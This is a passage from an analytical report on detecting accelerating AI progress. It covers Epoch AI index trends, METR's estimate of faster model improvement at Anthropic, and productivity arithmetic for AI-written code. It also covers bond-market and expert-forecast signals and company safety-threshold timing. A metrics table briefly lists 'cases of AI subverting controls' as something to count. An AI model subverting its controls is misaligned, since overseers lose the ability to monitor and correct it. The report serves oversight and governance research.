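According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out. Other models improved by 6 points a year. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024 and puts it at 90%. It also finds that time horizons started to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

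To check whether the speed-up was real, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early data and tested how well each predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures, including ECI and time horizons. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall, but several other curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and maths, where companies can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers.

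### Jumps and pauses from release dates

People outside a company learn what a model can do only when the company releases it, so they see even steady progress as a series of jumps. The table shows each new record on Epoch AI's index from August 2025 to June 2026, with the gain since the previous record converted to a yearly rate.

| Record holder | Released | Score | Days since previous record | Gain, in points per year |
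|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 61 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 42 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 23 | 32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 49 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 | 6 |

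Over the whole ten months, the record rose at about 15 points a year, close to the long-run rate of 14. A shorter window could have misled observers into reporting that the rate had more than doubled, if they looked only at November and December, or that it had slowed, if they looked only at the autumn or the new year. Most of the recent scores are also uncertain by two or three points in either direction, which is more than many of the gains.

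More frequent releases can look like faster progress too. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 14 points a year, and the company releases its latest version every 1 January. The score of its best public model, averaged over each year, also rises by 14 points a year. If the company switches to monthly releases, that average rises by about 20 points in the year of the switch, because improvements reach the public sooner. After that, it rises by 14 points a year again. Epoch AI avoids this problem in one version of its analysis by drawing straight lines between successive records.

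### Three months of releases

In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether a recent run of models marked a change of pace. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its much stronger Mythos model came two months later. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Mythos seemed to show about six months of progress in two months. But an outside estimate of its score on Epoch AI's original index put Mythos on trend.

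A commenter pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data. Mythos was far ahead of the trend for Anthropic's earlier models but roughly where people would have expected the best model from any company to be.

Todd thought that Mythos might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train Mythos, since it cost about five times as much to use. Todd considered these explanations more likely than AI speeding up Anthropic's research, but couldn't rule out a speed-up.

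Todd also looked at revenue, which is harder to game than a benchmark. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But total growth can accelerate even if no company grows faster than before. For example, one company might have revenue of $90 million that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another $10 million that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. The 81-fold annualised growth that Todd reports for Anthropic in early 2026 means that its revenue tripled in three months.

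Todd concluded that it was too early to tell and suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend, which is sensible but takes months.

### A doubling time that halved

METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow have also changed. It originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, and noted that the pace might have been faster since 2024, though only six models supported this. In early 2026 it added longer tasks to the test and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online post about the update, gives doubling times of four months for models from 2024–25 and three months for models from 2025 alone. A five-hour horizon would grow in a year to 16 hours with the original doubling time, 40 hours with the four-month one and 80 hours with the three-month one.

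The post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly expand the type of training behind the speed-up. One reader thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

The test also has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5 had reached five hours two and a half months earlier, so the low end of the interval would mean almost no progress, while the high end would mean that horizons had doubled about every three weeks. The problem remained in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development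 (R&D) and reported that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

Good benchmark results may not carry over to ordinary research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that this ratio is growing, so benchmarks overstate the pace of improvement as well as the level. If the ratio were constant, benchmarks would still give the right doubling time.

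### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI development has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they examined internal benchmark results, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

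METR compared the progress of Anthropic's models since October 2025 with their progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, and dated unreleased models from when most employees could use them. In its main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement drew partly on evidence that METR could not publish. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers speed up. The removed material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of what might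 hold research back.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be only about 1.2 times as fast. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. METR also thinks that other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, and that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

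The estimate matters for policy because Anthropic has a safety threshold at twice the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed that threshold by July.

These figures show a change that national productivity statistics don't. But METR published its assessment thirteen months after the faster period began, so a company's internal data are an early signal only for people who see them as they come in.

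### How the comparison changes the answer

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the method, such as the assumed distribution of question difficulty, gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on the break date. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary, gives three results from Anthropic's spring 2026 report on Mythos.

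| Models and break date | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, break in October 2025 | 1.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's Mythos report, break at Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 2.0 |
| Same report, break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 1.9 |
| Same report, break at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.3 |

The 4.3 figure comes from a rise of 67 points a year after the break, compared with 16 before it. But the later period was only about two months long. If Mythos's score was 3 points too high, that error alone would add roughly 18 points a year to the later rate, which is more than the whole earlier rate. Over a full year, the same error would add only 3 points a year.

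The earlier period can distort the ratio as well. METR notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025. If the rate rises from 15 points a year to 29, the ratio is 1.9, but it would be under 1.5 if the earlier rate were 20. The slow earlier progress is one of METR's two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

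The choice of models also affects whether the change looks like a step or a lasting acceleration. A gain of 29 points in a year could be steady progress at the new rate, or progress at 15 points a year plus a one-time jump of 14. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was just a jump. Including the unreleased models makes that much less plausible, because they kept improving quickly after Mythos. But a mixture is still possible, since dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well.

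In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the acceleration, arguing that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same a year later. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale training of reasoning models later. If AI assistance had then doubled the pace again, the best models overall should be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. Epoch AI's records up to June 2026 support this, with the best public score still rising at close to 14 points a year.

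METR's view that non-AI factors helped in late 2025 is compatible with part of this explanation. METR disagrees mainly about why progress was still fast a year later, and its reasons are among the evidence that Anthropic removed.

### Eight times the code

AI companies also publish figures on how much code they produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much faster research could have become as a result. (Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.)

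The calculation starts with one researcher:

increase in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, writing eight times as much code makes them only √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive, because they still have to think of ideas and interpret results.

Faster researchers also have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Kwa uses an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research:

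increase in the pace of research = (increase in researchers' output)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With no extra compute, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up research by a factor of 2.8^0.55 = 1.8.

| Increase in code | Increase in a researcher's output | Increase in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12-fold | 3.5-fold | 2-fold |
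| 100-fold | 10-fold | 3.5-fold |

Under a stricter bottleneck, every piece of code would need a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding would then only double a researcher's output, because the other half of the job would take as long as before, and researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. Kwa therefore takes the eightfold rise as evidence against this stricter bottleneck.

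However, some of the additional code may have little value. In an early trial by METR, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If AI inflates Anthropic's code by the same 1.8 times, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the pace of research rises only 1.5-fold. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. A reader who replied to Kwa described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Kwa still thinks AI coding tools have probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, and considers 2.5 times a reasonable guess.

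The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. If people write as much code as before and AI adds to it, a share of 50% means total code has doubled, 90% means it has grown tenfold and 99% means it has grown a hundredfold. But if AI only replaces code that people used to write, the share can reach 99% with no increase in total code. Once the share is above 90%, it also has little room to rise, however much faster research becomes.

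Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from METR's estimate back to the researchers' speed-up. AI improves through better methods and more training compute. If each contributes half of normal progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they contribute two-thirds. New methods depend on both researchers and the computers that run their experiments, so the researchers' own speed-up has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast, which gives a researcher speed-up of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first.

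Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to be 3.5 times as productive by Kwa's method and about ten times as productive by Cotra's. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra notes that this is close to her own figure. By Kwa's formula, a 12-fold speed-up would make research almost four times as fast, well above METR's estimate. Either the staff overestimated their speed-up or the formula understates the bottlenecks. METR gave the polls little weight, and programmers have misjudged the effect of AI on their work before.

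### Metrics that companies could collect

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of measurements to track how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving and whether people can still oversee the work. The table lists the main proposals and a limitation of using each one to detect fast change.

| Metric | Limitation |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Good results may not carry over to real projects |
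| Trials comparing people with and without AI | Slow, and people may refuse to work without AI |
| Staff surveys on productivity | People misjudge their own speed |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Companies may define "high-stakes" differently |
| How researchers spend their time | Requires detailed time records |
| Later reviews of how well oversight worked | Results arrive after the event |
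| Cases of AI subverting controls | Better monitoring can raise the count |
| Number of researchers | Can also change because of budgets or competition |
| How a company divides its computing power | Commercially sensitive |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers | Rises in any building boom |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Permission differs from actual use |

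One number, such as capital's share of spending, isn't enough to tell whether AI has taken over any research. If a company spends $4 billion on computers and $1 billion on researchers, capital's share is 80%. Doubling the spending on computers raises it to 89%, even if the company has just bought more chips and AI has taken over no research.

Trials would normally give the strongest evidence of how much AI helps, but AI's popularity has made them difficult to run. METR began a new trial with software developers in August 2025, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). If those who benefit most are the least willing to take part, the trial underestimates the benefit. Developers who run several AI agents at once also find it hard to say how long each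 task took. METR (2026) considers staff surveys useful despite their bias, because they are cheap and can cover questions that cannot be answered with benchmarks.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies begin with staff surveys, headcount and other easily gathered data. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Outside researchers could estimate some of the rest from public sources.

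They also recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. Combining metrics can also help identify the cause of an acceleration. If models improve faster while headcount and computing power grow at their usual rates, automation becomes a likelier explanation, but a new training method invented by people would produce the same pattern. Records of how researchers spend their time could help distinguish the two.

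## Asset prices and expert forecasts as advance signals

Company records can show that AI development has already sped up, but asset prices and forecasts can change earlier because they depend on what people expect. If investors learn that a drug will probably win approval next year, they bid up its maker's shares now. Similarly, if enough investors expected a burst in 2035, some prices would move years earlier.

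### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, should respond to expectations about AI. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, interest rates have to rise before anyone will lend. In simplified form:

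real interest rate = impatience + (θ × growth of consumption) + yearly risk of catastrophe − allowance for uncertainty

Impatience is how strongly people prefer having something now to having it a year later, and θ measures how quickly they value extra money less as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1%, θ is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year, with no risk or uncertainty. The real interest rate is then 1% + (2 × 2%) = 5%. If everyone came to expect 5% growth, the rate would be 1% + (2 × 5%) = 11%. The formula tends to give rates above those in real markets, so changes in rates are more informative than their level.

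A thirty-year interest rate reflects average growth over thirty years, so it dilutes a short burst. The standard burst adds 0.337 to total log growth, or 1.1 percentage points a year when spread over thirty years. With θ = 2, this would raise the thirty-year rate by 2.2 points, which is a large increase, but only if everyone were certain that the burst was coming.

If investors give the burst only a 10% chance, the effect on interest rates nearly disappears. People would be richer after a burst, so an extra dollar would be worth only e^(−2 × 0.337) = 0.51 times as much to them. The price of a bond that pays out in thirty years therefore falls to 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.51) = 0.951 times its previous level. Spread over thirty years, that fall raises the interest rate by 0.17 percentage points.

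| What investors expect in the next thirty years | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Standard burst, certain | 2.2 points |
| Standard burst, 10% chance | 0.17 points |
| Spike, certain | None |
| Growth of 5% instead of 2% in the last ten years, certain | 1.9 points |
| Growth of 30% instead of 2% in the last ten years, certain | 16 points |
| Catastrophe, 10% chance | 0.35 points |

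A spike has no effect on the bond's rate because the bond pays out after the gain has disappeared. A burst that is certain to happen and a modest acceleration in the final decade have almost the same effect, but comparing bonds of different lengths could distinguish them. If everyone expected a standard burst in year 20, the nineteen-year rate would not change and the twenty-one-year rate would rise by 3.2 percentage points. An acceleration would raise rates more gradually as bond length increased. In practice, investors would disagree about the date of a burst, which would make the jump less sharp.

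### What bond markets have done

In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They wrote that either AI was unlikely to transform the world in that time or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that such a transformation was unlikely, citing a thirty-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term interest rates fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

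The analysis was repeated 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to check whether the result was due to chance. Within 15 trading days of a release, the random dates gave a result as strong as the real one about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Within 30 trading days, they did so about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results.

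The falls in interest rates were concentrated around 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. So faster AI progress went with lower interest rates, the opposite of what the simple argument predicts. With θ = 2, the average release would correspond to a fall of either 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth or 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering.

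Neither interpretation fits easily with a long series of impressive models. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that the estimates are puzzlingly large when added up, implying that releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term rates by 1.5 percentage points. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren also found that rates rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

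Rates could also fall because investors expect faster growth. Growth brings in tax revenue, which makes government debt safer, so lenders accept less interest. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. If markets fully priced this in, nominal interest rates would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. In the formula above, the same extra growth would raise real rates by 0.2 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider whether rates fall because AI makes rich households richer and those households save much of the gain.

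*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts higher rates for a different reason. It models an economy in which AI takes over workers' income and the wealthiest households control most of the AI. In this model, competition to be wealthy when the AI arrives raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth mostly meant new products, for example, people might save more now to buy them later.

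The original argument has some support. Andrews and Farboodi cite newer work by Chow and colleagues, who found higher medium-term real interest rates in countries where people expected faster growth. Earlier studies, many of them using shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

### Why investors might not correct the price

An investor who expects a burst can bet on it by borrowing thirty-year bonds and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the interest rate rises by one point, a bond that makes a single payment after thirty years loses about a quarter of its value. But if the rate first falls by one point, the bond gains about 35%, and the investor may run out of money before other investors come to expect a burst. The winnings may also be worth little if AI brings extinction or abundance. The bet therefore pays best if other investors change their minds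 soon, well before AI has any transformative effect.

Most investors also can't see the unreleased models that METR assessed at Anthropic, so asset prices may not reflect the most important information. Interest rates also respond to many other things, including inflation, central banks and government borrowing.

A rise of several percentage points in long-term real rates would still be hard to ignore if none of these explained it. Rates at ordinary levels are only weak evidence that no burst is coming, because a 10% chance of a standard burst would move the thirty-year rate by less than the estimated effect of two model releases.

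### What expert panels expect

Forecasters can give separate answers about growth, timing and catastrophe, which a bond price combines. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The survey covers computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

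*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's most detailed survey on growth, which is separate from LEAP. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents forecast average US GDP growth over two five-year periods, first overall and then assuming "rapid" AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts.

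| Group (people in sample) | 2025–30, overall | 2025–30, if rapid | 2045–50, overall | 2045–50, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (69) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (52) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters (38) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public (401) | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. Even in that case, they expected growth of only 3.5% by mid-century, mainly because past technologies took decades to spread. Their 80% range was typically 1% to 7%.

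Later answers from LEAP were somewhat higher. In a survey from June and July 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth.

A few people expect much faster growth. One superforecaster, writing as Bayesian Investor in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), predicted US growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, and suspects that the AI company staff who took part in the survey were unusually cautious. Only 30 of the 2,209 AI industry professionals the researchers had listed completed it. Such a low response rate could have biased the results in either direction.

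### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasters have so far tended to underestimate AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, but both groups had given low probabilities to the AI progress that occurred. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows this for three benchmarks.

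| Benchmark | Experts' probability for the actual result | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

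These results concern what AI can do, and someone who underestimates AI's abilities may still be right about GDP. Karger and colleagues also asked about GDP growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2026, so the first direct check of the GDP forecasts will come in early 2027. Economists took about five years to recognise the productivity shifts of the 1970s and 1990s, which is a reason not to expect a panel to react quickly. Cotra nevertheless recommends LEAP in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, because it collects short-range predictions and the reasoning behind them, and people can later check who was right.

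### Questions that hide a burst

A question's wording can make a forecast misleading even if everyone answers carefully. For an early LEAP question, forecasters estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. Aigazine reported the answer as 23% odds of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate, and expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would also answer 23%. After readers pointed out the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

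The growth questions have a different problem because they leave out 2030 to 2044. Karger and colleagues calculate growth from GDP at the beginning and end of two five-year periods, so a forecaster who is certain of a standard burst in 2037 would give 2% for both, the same as someone who expects nothing unusual. Bayesian Investor quotes an economist from the survey who noticed this problem and wrote that growth in 2045–50 would probably be much lower if AI spreads through the economy in 2040–45 than if it spreads in 2045–50.

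Averaging growth over the forecast period can also hide a burst. The economists' forecast of 3.3% for rapid progress could mean steady growth of 3.3%, or growth of 2% interrupted by six months at an annualised 16%. A median forecast can hide any burst that the forecaster considers less likely than not. Someone who gives a standard burst a 40% chance, and otherwise expects 2% growth, has a median forecast of 2%. The survey also asked for a value that growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding, and this person would answer 9.1%. If they gave the burst an 8% chance, they would answer 2% to that question too.

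Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they combined the forecasts into a single distribution, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the measured spread. Some AI experts had forecast growth well above the cap. The survey also told people to enter −100% if human economic activity had ceased, so the same set of answers includes forecasts of both growth and catastrophe.

### A question about the peak

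A better question for detecting a burst would ask for the highest growth in any twelve months, and when it will occur. It could read as follows:

*For each quarter from the start of 2027 to the end of 2049, compare US real GDP with its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Assume that no catastrophe ends economic activity.*

1. *What is the highest growth this comparison will show? Give values that you think it has a 50%, 10% and 1% chance of exceeding.*
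2. *What is the chance that it will reach 10%? And 30%?*
3. *If it reaches 10%, in which quarter will the highest figure occur? Give an early, a middle and a late date.*
4. *How will GDP two years after that quarter compare with GDP in that quarter?*
5. *Separately, what is the chance of such a catastrophe before 2050?*

Like Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, this comparison excludes recoveries. The fourth answer separates a step from a spike.

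| What a forecaster expects | Original question, 2025–30 | Original question, 2045–50 | New question: highest growth | New question: date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | None |
| Standard burst, July–December 2037 | 2% | 2% | 43% | First quarter of 2038 |
| Spike that starts in July 2037 | 2% | 2% | 31% | Around the end of 2037 |
| Standard burst, July–December 2047 | 2% | 9.1% | 43% | First quarter of 2048 |
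| Growth of 5% from 2035 onwards | 2% | 5% | 5% | None |

The first three forecasters would give identical answers to the original question but different answers to the new one. The original is better for the last forecaster, whose 5% might not stand out as a peak, because the highest figure over a long period is partly luck. If yearly growth varies around 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 23 ordinary years would typically be about 5%. The new question therefore asks for a date only if growth reaches 10%, and a survey should keep the five-year average as well.

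Experts can already answer questions about uncertain dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If a panel answered the new question every year, a shift in the middle date from 2045 to 2041 would show that forecasters expected the burst sooner, even if their forecast for average growth stayed the same.

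## Thresholds, reporting schedules and time to act

An early signal helps only if people still have time to respond to it. An indicator is useful if:

sampling interval + publication lag + detection delay + decision time + implementation time < time from the first measurable sign to the harm

The sampling interval is the longest wait between a change and the first reading that covers it. Detection delay here means only the wait for further readings when one isn't enough to detect the change. Decision time is how long people take to agree on a response, and implementation time is how long the response takes to work.

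Suppose AI companies' models start to improve twice as fast on 1 July 2030. Six months later, on 1 January 2031, a standard burst in US output begins. It lasts until 30 June, and by then a government or company has used the upheaval to entrench itself. Officials need two months to decide and three months to act. These invented figures make the condition easy to check.

| Months | Quarterly GDP | Monthly report from AI companies |
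|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | 3 | 1 |
| Publication lag | 1 | 0.5 |
| Detection delay | 0 | 2 |
| Decision time | 2 | 2 |
| Implementation time | 3 | 3 |
| Total needed | 9 | 8.5 |
| Time from first sign to harm | 6 | 12 |

GDP fails by three months, although its first figure is conclusive. The companies' report needs three readings. If the best model's score used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28, it is only 3.5 points above trend after three months, slightly more than the usual error of two or three points. The report's total is almost the same as GDP's, but the report still passes because it measures something that changes earlier.

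Steps other than measurement take up more than half of each total. Replacing the monthly report with a weekly one would shorten the sampling interval by about three weeks. Agreeing in advance on a trigger (a rule that ties a measured value to an action) could cut the time needed for a decision from two months to a week. Even then, acting on GDP data in this example would take more than seven months unless officials had also prepared the response beforehand.

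### Three thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) each contain such a trigger for AI that speeds up its own development. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, proposes another for any AI company to adopt.

| | Forethought's proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI ("critical" level) |
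|---|---|---|---|
| What has to speed up | Software progress | Overall AI capabilities | Arrival of a new generation of models |
| Baseline | 2020–23 | Fastest extended progress without much help from AI | 2024 |
| Speed-up | 2 times (warning), 3 times (danger) | 2 times | 5 times |
| Window | 18 months, or 6 if AI is very likely the cause | None fixed, and a forecast is enough | Several months |
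| Who decides | The company | The company | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Response | Pause unless strong protections are in place | Stronger security and monitoring, outside review | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |

Each has an alternative test based on what AI can do. Anthropic's threshold, for example, is also met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

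The speed-ups in the table aren't directly comparable, because some measure overall progress and others measure only software progress. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and software contribute equally. Software must then progress three times as fast to double the overall pace, as in Cotra's calculation. Forethought's danger level is at about that pace of software progress. On the same assumption, Forethought's warning level, a doubling of the pace of software progress, would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would require software to progress nine times as fast.

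How hard a threshold is to reach depends on its baseline as well as its multiple. According to Anthropic's online record of changes to the policy (2026), version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–24 progress into one. In version 3.4, Anthropic compares the current rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and also with the rate it would otherwise expect. This makes a doubling harder to reach, because the fastest stretch of any period is at least as fast as the average. Also, nobody can observe the rate that would have occurred without AI.

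### How long the rules wait

Forethought would trigger its warning when a company makes three years of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months. If the computing power the company needed to train a given model used to halve every year, the warning would come after an eightfold reduction in 18 months. The long window makes a false alarm from a single discovery less likely. If a discovery suddenly adds six months' worth of progress, the average pace over 18 months is 1.33 times the old pace, well below the threshold. Over six months, it is twice the old pace, enough to trigger the warning.

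The long window is also slow to detect a sudden change. If progress jumps to *k* times the old pace, the 18-month rule takes 18 ÷ (*k* − 1) months to trigger. When AI is very likely the cause, Forethought would allow a shorter rule, one year of progress in six months, which takes 6 ÷ (*k* − 1) months to trigger.

| Software progress jumps to | 18-month rule responds after | 6-month rule responds after |
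|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 18 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 9 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 10 times | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Forethought would have companies measure every two months, which could delay the alarm by up to another two months. If the pace tripled at once, a company would be at the danger level for nine months before the main warning. Forethought knows about this weakness, and its second warning sign is a test of whether AI can carry out research tasks on its own. In its example, the test has ten tasks, and a company argues that an AI that can't do five of them won't speed up research much. The test has to be easy enough that no AI could fail it and still triple the pace.

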